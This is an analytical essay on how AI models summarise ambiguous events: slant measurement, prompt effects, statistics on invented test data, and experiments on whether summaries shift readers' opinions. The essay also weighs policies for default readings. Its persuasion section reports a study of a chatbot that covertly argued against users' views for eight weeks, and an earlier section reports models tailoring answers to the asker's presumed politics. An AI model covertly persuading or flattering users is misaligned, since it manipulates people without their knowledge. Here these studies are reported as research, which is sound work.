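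Ratings of perceived slant don't measure whether a summary departs from the evidence. Hall argues that contested political questions have no correct answer, so the ratings can only compare models with each other. He also told Harrison that an answer people consider neutral may be factually wrong. This matters more for events than for policy questions. If clear footage showed an officer shoving a protester, many readers might consider "the cause of the fall is disputed" neutral, but it would be a poor summary.

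### The prompt

Much of what a study calls a default may come from how the researchers asked. Törnberg and Schimmel gave six models 500 partisan survey questions. With the plain prompt, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. When the researchers added "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" before each question, the share fell to 14–43 percent. The equivalent sentence from a progressive Democrat raised it only to 85–93 percent.

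This asymmetry could partly be a ceiling effect, since the models had less room to move left. Törnberg and Schimmel also suggest that the plain prompt isn't neutral. When asked to describe who was probably asking, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic 94 percent of the time. When asked which answer that person wanted, they chose the one Democrats prefer 75 percent of the time. A model's account of its own guesses may not explain its behaviour, and opinion questions are more likely to prompt flattery than requests for summaries are. But a researcher could easily test whether adding "I was at the march" to the prompt changes a model's summary of the march.

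Instructions with no political content can matter as much. The Washington Post asked chatbots political questions in 2026 and counted the answers that gave only left-leaning arguments. Its prompt limited answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* describes a replication that removed these restrictions step by step. The first row below gives the Post's figures, which the replication roughly matched.

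| Version of the test | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's prompt | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The last row keeps the same prompt but leaves out questions for which few Democrats or few Republicans hold the view the test assigned to their side, such as whether the US should conquer territory for resources. The word limit doesn't force every model to be one-sided, since Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93 percent of the time in the Post's own test, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Mentioning both sides is also a weak standard. With stricter scoring, 72.6 percent of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left.

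Users choose how long a summary should be, so there's no single correct length. A model might give both accounts of the march in a paragraph but only the police account in a headline. Researchers should test the lengths people ask for and report the results for each.

Product settings make it harder to compare models from different companies. Anthropic tested its own models with the system prompt from its Claude app but tested GPT-5 without one, and it acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness. The resulting scores therefore describe particular configurations. The studies of airstrikes and the war in Ukraine suggest that tests should also vary the language. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites work by Yuksel and colleagues in which models' political orientation shifted with the language of the query.

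A rewording control measures how much of the difference between answers comes from the prompt's wording. Abboud and colleagues reworded only the opening sentence of their prompts and left the countries unchanged. The answers still differed substantially, but swapping the countries produced differences that were 1.24 points larger on their 15-point scale. Without the control, they would have mistaken all of the inconsistency for bias.

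### Human disagreement

Suppose 20 people read the record of the march. Nine think the collision was an accident, seven think the officer shoved the protester, and four say they can't tell. If researchers use the most common answer as the reference label, a model that always writes "bumped into" will score 100 percent, while a model whose summaries match the panel's split will score only 45 percent. For an ambiguous event, it makes more sense to keep all 20 answers and compare the distribution of the model's readings with theirs.

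Research on *label variation*, including work by Aroyo and Welty and by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, treats disagreement between careful readers as information about the text. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) tested this idea by having three doctoral students and 13 models independently apply the same coding rules to 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. In the seven studies where the students agreed most, the models matched one student on about 89 percent of the texts where the other two agreed and 66 percent of the texts where they disagreed. The models also disagreed more with each other on texts that divided the students. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that disagreement among human annotators predicted models' agreement with them better than the annotators' demographics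 did.

Some disagreement only means that the instructions were vague. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified the rules for one study, chance-corrected agreement among the three students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Researchers should clarify their rules before scoring summaries, for example by deciding whether "pushed past" counts as an accusation. But the rules shouldn't decide what happened in the event itself. A rule that every unclear collision is an accident would produce excellent agreement, but only by removing the ambiguity the study is about.

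Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range when some labels remain in doubt. If 300 of 1,000 summaries are clearly charitable, 600 clearly aren't, and 100 could be labeled either way, the charitable share is between 30 and 40 percent.

A panel of 20 people gives only a rough picture of how people interpret any one event, because a 45 percent share has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. The panel also represents only the people on it. Kahan and colleagues' protest experiment suggests that a panel of the marchers' sympathisers would produce a different distribution for the same footage.

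### A test on invented data

The data in this example are invented. A researcher writes 60 short records that leave the actor's intent open. Each record has two versions, which differ only in whether the actor belongs to group A or group B. A model writes 20 plain summaries of each version, for 2,400 in all. Scorers who can't see the group give each summary −1 if it is uncharitable to the actor, 0 if it leaves the intent open or gives several readings, and +1 if it is charitable.

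For comparison, 20 people summarise each version under the same instructions, and nobody sees both versions of an event. The same scorers rate these summaries.

| | Uncharitable (−1) | Open or several (0) | Charitable (+1) | Mean lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, group A | 120 | 600 | 480 | +0.30 |
| Model, group B | 300 | 600 | 300 | 0.00 |
| People, group A | 210 | 660 | 330 | +0.10 |
| People, group B | 270 | 660 | 270 | 0.00 |

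The calculations are simple:

- Mean lean: (780 charitable − 420 uncharitable) / 2,400 = +0.15
- Gap between actors: 0.30 − 0.00 = 0.30
- Share left open: 1,200 / 2,400 = 50 percent
- Difference from the panel: 0.15 − 0.05 = +0.10

Compared with the human panel, the model treats group B about the same but is more generous to group A. The panel also favours group A slightly, which may be a prejudice of its own, so matching it exactly wouldn't make the model fair.

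A mean lean of zero can describe very different models:

| Model | Mean lean | Gap between actors | Share left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always leaves the matter open | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Excuses half the time and condemns half the time, for both groups | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Always excuses group A and condemns group B | 0 | 2 | 0% |

The second model would give users a confident verdict that depended on chance, and the third would have the largest double standard the scale allows. Comparing whole distributions separates the first two models from the panel and from each other. To match the panel's overall shares, 45 percent of the first model's summaries would have to change category, compared with 55 percent of the second's and 7.5 percent of the original model's. A real study should make this comparison for each event, because a model could match the totals while excusing the actors whom people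 condemned and vice versa.

The gap of 0.30 also needs a margin of error. Treating the 2,400 summaries as independent gives a standard error of 0.028 and a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.35. That interval is far too narrow for conclusions about events in general. All 20 summaries of a version come from the same record, so a detail that makes the model's summaries more favorable to group A can affect all of them. In the emergency-call audit, the same cue raised the priority of one call and lowered that of another, which thousands more answers about the first call would not have revealed.

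The researcher should instead calculate one gap for each event and see how much the 60 gaps vary. Suppose their standard deviation is 0.6:

standard error = 0.6 / √60 = 0.077

The confidence interval now runs from 0.15 to 0.45, nearly three times as wide as before. Collecting 200 summaries of each version instead of 20 would barely narrow it. If random differences between samples account for about 6 percent of the variance in the gaps, the standard error would fall only to about 0.075. Writing 240 events instead of 60 would halve the standard error and require far fewer summaries than collecting 200 per version.

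Abboud and colleagues handled this by resampling their scenario templates. For the example here, a computer would draw 60 events at random from the original 60, allowing repeats, and keep every summary of each event it drew. It would then recalculate the gap, repeat the process 10,000 times and report the range containing the middle 95 percent of the results. The same reasoning applies to the study of perceived slant, where 180,126 evaluations are strong evidence about 30 political questions but much weaker evidence about political questions in general. And if all 60 events in the example were protest marches, even a correct interval wouldn't show how the model summarises workplace complaints.

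## Do default readings change what people think?

A model can have a stable default reading without changing what readers think. Readers bring their own frames, as Entman pointed out, and may read a loaded verb without adopting the judgement it implies. To test whether a summary's reading affects people's views, researchers give people different summaries of the same events and then ask everyone the same questions.

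*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing a default reading. In it, 1,912 Americans read about two events. One was the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was the 1968 campaign by the Third World Liberation Front, a movement of student groups who wanted courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour.

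Participants read either Wikipedia's summaries or one of three versions by GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model to write as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they gave it political opinions taken from survey data. All versions were factually accurate. After each summary, participants answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

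| Version | Mean opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

(The liberal difference is 0.21 rather than 0.20 because of rounding.) *Cohen's d* is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread:

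d = (mean of one group − mean of the other) / standard deviation

A d of 0.14 is small. If opinions follow a bell curve, a random reader of the default summaries would be more liberal than a random reader of Wikipedia about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the summaries made no difference. The 0.10-point change could come from one reader in ten moving by a full point. Shu and colleagues describe it as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, but that is mostly because 3.47 rounds to 3 and 3.57 rounds to 4.

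Still, the default summaries had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones, and nobody had asked for a slant.

### How solid is the default effect?

The default effect wasn't significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately, which by itself isn't surprising given the smaller samples. With about 480 people per version, the overall difference has a standard error of about 0.05, just small enough for significance. In a third of the sample, the standard error would be about 0.08, and a real effect of 0.10 would be significant only about one time in five.

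But the researchers also ran Bayesian analyses, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect. These moderately favoured no effect in all three groups, which is hard to reconcile with an overall effect. Chance could explain the apparent overall effect, because if slightly more liberals happened to get the default version, its average would rise without anyone changing their mind. The evidence for the deliberately liberal version is stronger, since it moved every group by 0.18 to 0.21 points. The conservative version had a significant effect only on conservatives.

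The study also had no group that read nothing, so the 0.10 difference between GPT-4o and Wikipedia could come from GPT-4o leaning left, Wikipedia's texts leaning right, or both.

Both events were also campaigns that the left tends to support, so a summary favorable to the strikers will count as liberal even if the model favors protesters of every sort. Shu and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation, because GPT-4o also tended to write liberal-framed summaries of anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots. It did so without the historian role too. However, these extra tests did not measure the summaries' effect on readers, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

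For ambiguous events, the choice of questions matters as much as the size of the effect. Participants gave their views on strikes in general, not on whether the Seattle strikers had behaved well. A summary might greatly change a reader's view of one event while hardly affecting their general politics. Moreno-Medina and colleagues did ask their readers about blame, and the wording affected the answers. A person, not a language model, wrote those stories, but a charitable or uncharitable summary should affect blame most directly.

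### Summaries slanted on purpose

Other experiments have found larger effects, usually with summaries that researchers slanted on purpose. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results about four debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary, and others had one that emphasised either benefits or harms. The table gives Cohen's d for each kind of summary compared with no summary.

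| Outcome | Benefits emphasised | Harms emphasised |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | 0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intention to act | 0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Support for related policies | 0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

Two people who read opposite summaries would therefore differ in attitude by about half a standard deviation on average. That is nearly four times the gap between GPT-4o's default and Wikipedia. But the summaries were deliberately opposed, so the result shows how much framing can change attitudes and doesn't measure the effect of a model's default. The benefit summaries had more effect on people who knew little about the issue and on people who trusted AI in general. The effect of prior knowledge matters for ambiguous events because people often ask for a summary of an event when they know nothing about it.

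Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle, though only the harm summaries showed a significant difference on their own. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, studied order more closely, using Amazon products. Their 278 participants saw the seller's description of a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and some garbage bags. They then read an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four actual reviews, or the reviews followed by the summary. After each step, they rated the product on a five-point scale. The coefficients of the researchers' statistical model imply these average shifts in the direction of the summary:

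| | Positive summary | Negative summary |
|---|---|---|
| Summary before reviews | 0.30 | 1.48 |
| Summary after reviews | 0.16 | 0.62 |

A negative summary that came first shifted people's opinions by about a point and a half. Positive and negative summaries probably differed in effect partly because the seller's description was already flattering, so a positive summary could add little. The researchers also made the negative summaries by hand, reversing every judgement in a real one, and Amazon's own summaries are rarely so harsh.

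The reviews influenced participants about equally whether they came first or second. When the reviews contradicted the summary, participants sided more with the reviews. So reading the source can undo much of a summary's influence, at least for reviews of garbage bags. But a summary saves time only if people don't read everything it covers. Wang and colleagues cite Pew Research Center findings that people click on fewer links when a search page includes an AI summary.

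People also misjudged what had influenced them. In about 28 percent of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had changed their rating more. Asking users whether a summary swayed them is therefore a weak test of whether it did.

The most dramatic number comes from a similar experiment by Alessa and colleagues, in which people were reported to be "32% more likely" to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent for readers of the original reviews. That is an increase of 32 percentage points, or 62 percent in relative terms.

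But only 70 people took part, and the researchers chose examples where the model had drastically changed the framing, such as from negative to positive. In an earlier version of the study, models turned a negative Amazon review into a positive summary in only 1.4 to 2.2 percent of cases. If each such reversal raises intended purchases by 32 points and 2 percent of summaries contain one, the average increase across all summaries is 0.64 points. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably make some people less likely to buy.

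### Eight weeks of covert argument

All of these experiments questioned people straight after they had read something. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied a much longer period. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions:

- a chatbot that covertly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally
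- an unmodified chatbot
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

The covert chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations over the eight weeks, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The open conversation may have persuaded people more because it was entirely about the policy, while the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to arise. People's awareness of the persuasion is a less likely explanation, because in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its effect on all 60 of the British policy issues tested.

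The 0.034 is an average over all participants, many of whom may never have discussed economic policy with the chatbot, so interpreting it requires knowing how often the topic came up. If only one participant in ten had raised it, an effect of 0.34 on those people would give the same average. The average is the right figure for estimating the effect on elections, because real users would raise the topic just as rarely, but it could be far too low as an estimate of the effect of each slanted answer.

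The estimate is also imprecise. If the three groups were equal in size, the margin of error for comparing two of them would be about 0.09 standard deviations, or somewhat less after adjusting for people's earlier views. The experiment makes a large effect from this kind of chatbot very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a true effect of 0.08 standard deviations.

### Do small effects add up?

People who worry about default readings often argue that a small push matters because users get it again and again. A simple model shows what this requires. Suppose that someone reads one slanted summary a week, that each adds an effect *e*, and that a share *r* of the accumulated effect survives from one week to the next. After *n* weeks, the total is

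e × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹)

The table uses Shu and colleagues' 0.14 for e and gives the total in standard deviations.

| Share that survives each week | After 8 weeks | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.12 | 7.28 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0% | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The growth in the top row can't continue for long, because a shift of 7.28 standard deviations would put the average reader far beyond the most extreme opinions in the original population. It has to stop, either because readers forget or because the fiftieth summary adds little to the first forty-nine. If half the effect disappears each week, growth is nearly over within a month, and a year of slanted summaries shifts opinion about as much as eight weeks of them.

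Even the figure in the bottom row is four times the effect that Velez and colleagues measured. Their participants may have encountered the slant less than once a week, each covert argument may have had a much smaller effect than a history summary, or the effects may have faded before the final survey.

There is some evidence about how long such effects last, but it comes from persuasive conversations rather than summaries. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI's effect on people's policy views fell from 12.9 percentage points immediately after a conversation to 1.9 points when participants were contacted again in September 2026. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports effects that lasted up to 21 days. In that experiment,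 conversations made people less confident in their views but never more confident, even when the AI had instructions to strengthen those views. If summaries work the same way, a default reading that matches a reader's view may do little to strengthen it, however often the reader sees it.

None of this settles whether default readings change what people think, because they differ from covert arguments in ways that could make their effect larger or smaller. Every request for a summary is an exposure, so a heavy user might get hundreds in a year. The reader often has no prior view of the event to defend. A default also gives the reader no argument to reject. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, defines persuasion as offering reasons that people can inspect, and a phrase like "bumped into" doesn't offer any.

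On the other hand, those hundreds of summaries concern different events. Their effects would add up only if readers came to think better of the police after reading many summaries that excused individual officers, and if the model leaned the same way most of the time. Errors in opposite directions, like those in the emergency-call audit, would partly cancel out. The effect also depends on what people would have read otherwise. The browser summaries were less slanted overall than the articles, so someone who switched from partisan articles to summaries might end up with more moderate views.

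Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power AI shows in studies hasn't appeared in the real world. This is a fair challenge to predictions of AI-run propaganda, but any effect of a default reading would be hard to detect. Researchers can study a campaign by comparing the voters it targets with those it doesn't. A popular model gives its default reading to everyone who uses it, and people who avoid AI are a poor comparison group because they differ from users in many other ways.

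### An experiment on accumulation

A direct test would need to control the default reading. Researchers could recruit people who already use a chatbot to summarise the news and randomly assign them to one of two versions for six months. One would write its usual summaries. The other would summarise the same articles at the same length but leave an actor's motive open whenever the article does. Nobody would receive propaganda, so the experiment would be easier to justify than one with a covertly hostile chatbot.

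The researchers would also have to vary how many of the usual summaries people get, to tell whether the effects build up or each fade quickly. Some participants could get the usual summaries for every story about police and protesters, and others for only one in four of those stories. The software would record how many each person opened.

Every month, participants would answer general questions about the police, then watch an unfamiliar clip, like the silent video of the march, and explain why the protester fell. The clip is the better test because people who had repeatedly read summaries favorable to officers might start to see accidents where others see shoves well before their survey answers changed. The gap between the answers of groups assigned different versions should grow each month if effects accumulate, faster at the higher dose, and level off if they fade. A final survey a month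 after everyone had stopped using the assigned versions would show how much of the effect remained.

The main obstacle is sample size. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.14 standard deviations, an experiment needs about 800 people in each group, and that rises to about 13,600 for a difference of 0.034. Asking the same people every month would reduce these numbers, but an academic team would still struggle to recruit enough participants, while a company that runs a chatbot could do it easily.

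## Should a model have a default reading?

It is uncertain how much a default reading changes readers' opinions, but a model that summarises the march still has to choose a verb. Developers can influence that choice through training and instructions, or leave it to whatever tendencies the model learned from its training data.

To compare the options, suppose the silent video comes with a newspaper article headlined "Officer barges protester to the ground". In the article, the protester says the officer shoved her, and the police say the two collided by accident. A bystander with no connection to either side says she saw the officer push the protester. A user asks for a one-sentence summary of "this case of police brutality".

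| Policy | Possible summary |
|---|---|
| Describe only what is established | "An officer and a protester collided and she fell; accounts differ on why." |
| Give the actor the benefit of the doubt | "An officer accidentally bumped into a protester, who fell." |
| Keep the source's frame | "An officer barged a protester to the ground." |
| State the reading the evidence best supports | "An officer probably pushed a protester, who fell." |
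| Follow the user's frame | "In another case of police brutality, an officer knocked a protester down." |

### Describing only what is established

A summary that leaves the cause open rarely turns out to have been wrong. If footage from a second camera appears, it may show that "accidentally bumped into" was false when it was written, while "accounts differ on why" will only be out of date. Leaving the cause open also lets readers decide for themselves who was to blame.

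Critics of journalistic objectivity would reply that somebody still has to decide what counts as established. The press critic Jay Rosen attacks what he calls the "view from nowhere", a phrase he took from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. He argues that reporters claim authority by presenting themselves as having no viewpoint, when their choice of facts and words already reflects one.

Daniel Hallin's *The "Uncensored War"* (1986), a study of American coverage of Vietnam, helps explain where such viewpoints go unnoticed. Hallin divides topics into three spheres. In the sphere of legitimate controversy, journalists balance the two sides. In the sphere of consensus, they see no need to, because they assume everyone agrees. In the sphere of deviance, they feel free to ignore or condemn a view. A newsroom that trusts the police might therefore print "officers were clearing the road" as fact but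 attribute "the march was peaceful" to the organisers. A model trained on that newsroom's articles could learn to do the same.

Leaving the cause open can also help one side more than the other. The police lose little if nobody establishes why the protester fell, but she has to persuade someone to investigate. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that taking no position implicitly favours the stronger side.

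Every description has some frame, but some are more slanted than others. Fisher and colleagues quote the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". "Collided" involves less interpretation of the video than "barged" does. A practical check is whether both people would accept a sentence as true, even if they consider it incomplete. The protester might reject "collided" because it treats her and the officer alike, but she could probably accept "she fell when she and an officer came into contact".

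### The benefit of the doubt

A rule of charity is attractive because accusations spread easily and the accused person usually can't answer them. Research on hostile attribution bias also found that some people see hostility too readily, and a charitable summary might counteract this. Neither of the two respected principles that seem to support the rule supports it for descriptions of acts.

One possible default is the principle of charity from philosophy. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine considered how a linguist could translate an unknown language. If her translation has the speakers constantly asserting obvious contradictions, she should first suspect that she has mistranslated them. Donald Davidson extended the idea to interpretation in general. In one of his examples, a ketch sails past and a companion with good eyesight says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both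 have two masts, but the rear mast stands in a different place. It may make more sense to conclude that the companion uses the word "yawl" for ketches than that he has misjudged where the mast stands.

Davidson thought that to work out what someone's words mean, interpreters have to assume that most of what the person believes is true, since otherwise they would have nothing to connect the words to. But anyone can describe two people colliding without first assuming that either is innocent.

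Charity in this sense also makes people come out rational and mostly right, but not necessarily blameless. An officer who pushed a marcher off the road because he wanted it cleared acted intelligibly. Davidson once went further and wrote that we look for a theory on which a person loves the good as well as believing truths. But he was describing how we make sense of a person's attitudes as a whole, and someone who mostly wants good things can still shove a protester.

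The principle does apply to the statements in the record. If the officer wrote "I moved her back", a summariser has to decide whether he meant that he pushed her or waved her away, and it should prefer a meaning that fits the rest of his statement. It should apply the same rule to the protester's words.

The other principle is the presumption of innocence. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove guilt, usually beyond reasonable doubt. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this makes a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 percent.

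Courts need a default rule because they have to convict or acquit, and a conviction lets the state punish someone. A summariser can write that the cause is unclear, an option a jury doesn't have. An acquittal also isn't a finding that nothing happened. In 1995, a criminal jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of two killings, and in 1997 a civil jury, which needed less proof, found him liable for the deaths.

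The presumption of innocence limits some descriptions. In *Allenet de Ribemont v. France* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation after senior police officers had publicly named a man as an instigator of a murder before any trial. The rule forbids officials to declare a suspect guilty before trial, and a model that drafts police press releases should follow it too. But following it doesn't require calling the death an accident.

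### Who pays for a mistake

The case for charity then has to rest on consequences. An uncharitable error can defame the officer, perhaps by name and to his employer, while a charitable one can omit the protester's account, so that readers never learn she made a complaint. Suppose we assign invented numbers to these harms, and a small one to the harm of leaving readers without an answer.

| | If he shoved her | If it was an accident |
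|---|---|---|
| Summary condemns | 0 | 10 |
| Summary excuses | 5 | 0 |
| Summary leaves it open | 1 | 1 |

If the probability of a shove is *p*, the expected loss is 10 × (1 − *p*) for condemning, 5 × *p* for excusing, and 1 for leaving the matter open. Condemning is best when *p* is above 90 percent, excusing is best when it is below 20 percent, and leaving the matter open is best in between. Without the open option, the model should condemn when *p* is above two thirds and excuse otherwise, so the benefit of the doubt matters most when the model has to choose between the two.

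The penalty for each error depends on the setting. Suppose the record is a workplace complaint, and the personnel manager reads only the summary before deciding whether to investigate. If the penalty for wrongly excusing the accused is now 20, the model should excuse them only when *p* is below 5 percent. If the summary will appear publicly beside a private person's name and the penalty for wrongly condemning them is 50, the model should condemn them only when *p* is at least 98 percent. In both cases, the model should leave the matter open over a wider range of *p*, but a model that excuses people by default can't adjust to either change.

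A rule of charity also has a systematic bias, even if a model applies it to everyone. Suppose that in 100 incidents at marches, an officer moved into a protester 80 times and a protester moved into an officer 20 times, and that half of each group were deliberate. A model that calls them all accidents will miss 40 deliberate shoves by officers and 10 by protesters. It would score perfectly on a test with matched pairs, because swapping the officer and the protester wouldn't change its reading. But the rule still favors officers overall, because they more often made the contact. It would likewise favor managers who discipline employees and teachers who punish pupils.

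Reading the protester's complaint charitably as well doesn't help much. The kindest reading that still excuses the officer is that the protester made an honest mistake, so a model that follows the rule always rejects her account.

A defender of charity could propose a narrower rule, under which a model never supplies a bad motive that the record lacks. That is sensible, but there is no reason to let the model supply good motives either, since "trying to keep the crowd out of traffic" is as much of a guess as "to break up the march". If the rule excludes both, it becomes the same as the first policy, which is to describe only what is established. Excluding good motives matters in practice because at least one model, the one that Wu and Shi tested, already favours charitable readings.

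### Keeping the source's frame

Someone who asks for a summary of an article usually wants to know what the article says. If the reporter accuses the officer and the summary doesn't, the reader gets a false idea of the article. Liscio and colleagues measured this loss. A summary that keeps the frame also leaves responsibility for the accusation with the newspaper, whose editors can defend or correct it.

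When a summary includes "An officer barged a protester to the ground" without attributing the claim, one newspaper's accusation looks like a fact that the assistant has checked. Two users who paste in conflicting articles would also get opposite accounts of the same collision, each stated with equal confidence.

Attribution solves most of this. "The article says that an officer barged a protester to the ground" preserves the frame and makes clear whose it is. It isn't a complete legal defence, since English and American law generally treat a person who repeats a libel as responsible for it too, with exceptions such as fair reports of court proceedings. If the user uploads only the silent video, there is no frame to attribute, and a thread of forty messages may have several conflicting frames.

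### Following the evidence

If the police account were plainly false, "accounts differ on why" would be a poor summary. Stating the best-supported reading avoids this false balance, and people expect doctors and accident investigators to do the same.

For the march, however, the best-supported reading depends on how often such collisions are shoves, a figure the article doesn't contain. Suppose that the bystander's statement is 20 times as likely after a shove as after an accident. If 10 percent of such collisions are shoves, her statement raises the probability of a shove to 69 percent. If only 2 percent are, it raises the probability to 29 percent. "Probably pushed" is right only in the first case, and a reader can't see which starting figure the model relied on. A prejudice about police officers or protesters could therefore get into a summary and look like a judgement of the evidence.

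Footage from the second camera makes the starting figure matter much less, as in the earlier comparison of two officers. If the footage is independent of the bystander, it raises the two probabilities from 69 and 29 percent to 99 and 95 percent. Given the costs in the table, a model should leave the matter open without the footage and say plainly with it that the officer shoved her. The first and fourth policies then work as one rule, with a high threshold for stating anything as fact.

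Below the threshold, the model can still report the evidence. "A bystander says she saw him push" lets readers apply their own view of how common shoves are. Leaving out the bystander because her statement wasn't conclusive would leave the cause open but be unfair to the protester.

### Following the user

The user may have a good reason for wanting one side. The protester's lawyer needs the strongest case that the officer shoved her, and a model that always gave both sides would be useless for that job. Another argument for allowing one-sided summaries is that adults can decide for themselves which perspective to read.

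But the officer isn't the user, and he hasn't agreed to anything. The user's phrase also isn't evidence of what happened. "This case of police brutality" may be a deliberate instruction, a guess based on the headline, or a phrase the user copied from a friend. If the model repeats it, the user may take the summary as confirmation of their own assumption. Törnberg and Schimmel's results suggest this risk is real, because a single sentence about the asker's politics changed many of the models' answers.

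A model can handle most of these prompts by distinguishing requests from assumptions. "Write the protester's side for her lawyer" is a request, and the model should follow it and label the result as an argument. "Summarise this case of police brutality" contains an assumption, which the model can drop without refusing the task. For prompts that fall in between, a short label such as "From the protester's point of view" adds only a few words.

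### Approximating neutrality

Fisher and colleagues use political theory to reach a similar mixture of policies. They argue that complete neutrality is impossible, partly because the ideal already favours certain values, such as tolerance, and the position between left and right is itself a political position. Success is also hard to judge because nobody can fully observe an action's consequences or its author's intent. Models add technical obstacles, since their training data and human feedback contain biases, and a model that is neutral on average may still be biased in a particular answer.

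They therefore propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. Four apply to a single answer, three to a system's behaviour as a whole, and one to all the systems people can choose from. The examples use the march to illustrate these approaches.

| Technique | What it could mean for the march |
|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to summarise the incident |
| Avoidance | It describes the size of the march and leaves out the fall |
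| Reasonable pluralism | It gives every reasonable account |
| Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the summary as one-sided |
| Uniform neutrality | It gives the same summary whoever asks and whatever the march is for |
| Reflective neutrality | It gives police supporters the excusing version and the marchers' supporters the condemning one |
| System transparency | The developer publishes how often the model excuses officers |
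| Neutrality through diversity | Models with different leanings compete, and users compare them |

Fisher and colleagues rate each technique on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency, and none does well on all five. They count avoidance as fair, which makes sense for questions like how much of the budget to spend on schools. It makes less sense for an event, because leaving out the fall helps whoever caused it. Refusal is similarly unfair if a model refuses more often for one side's marches. The 100 incidents above show that uniform neutrality is necessary but not enough.

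They also checked which of the four answer-level techniques existing models used. On political opinion questions, GPT-4o gave several viewpoints 99.3 percent of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21 percent of its answers and Llama 3.3 did so in 8 percent. Models can evidently also give balanced answers where the researchers wanted a direct one. When asked about universal human rights, Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints 68.8 percent of the time and avoided the question another 16.7 percent of the time.

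GPT-4o labelled all the answers, including its own. Two people checked 15 answers per dataset, with 75 percent agreement. The models are also old, and none of the questions asked for an account of an event. The results are therefore better evidence that these habits exist than of how current models summarise events.

### What developers ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version of October 29, 2026 reorganises the guidance around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

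Honesty includes being truthful about uncertainty, which counts against both "accidentally" and "barged" when the only evidence is a silent video. Care includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected, here both the officer and the protester, so it doesn't settle which error is worse.

Faithfulness to intent partly supports using the user's frame. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that users can still explicitly override the Spec's user-level principles. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists two relevant rules that an earlier version put at that level: to assume an objective point of view, and to present perspectives from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion. Under those rules, the model would start from an objective summary, but the protester's lawyer could ask for something else.

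Mowshowitz describes a new discussion of ambiguity that is about unclear requests, where the model should cover the possible meanings or ask. Unclear events are a different problem, because asking the user won't reveal what happened. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance for difficult cases.

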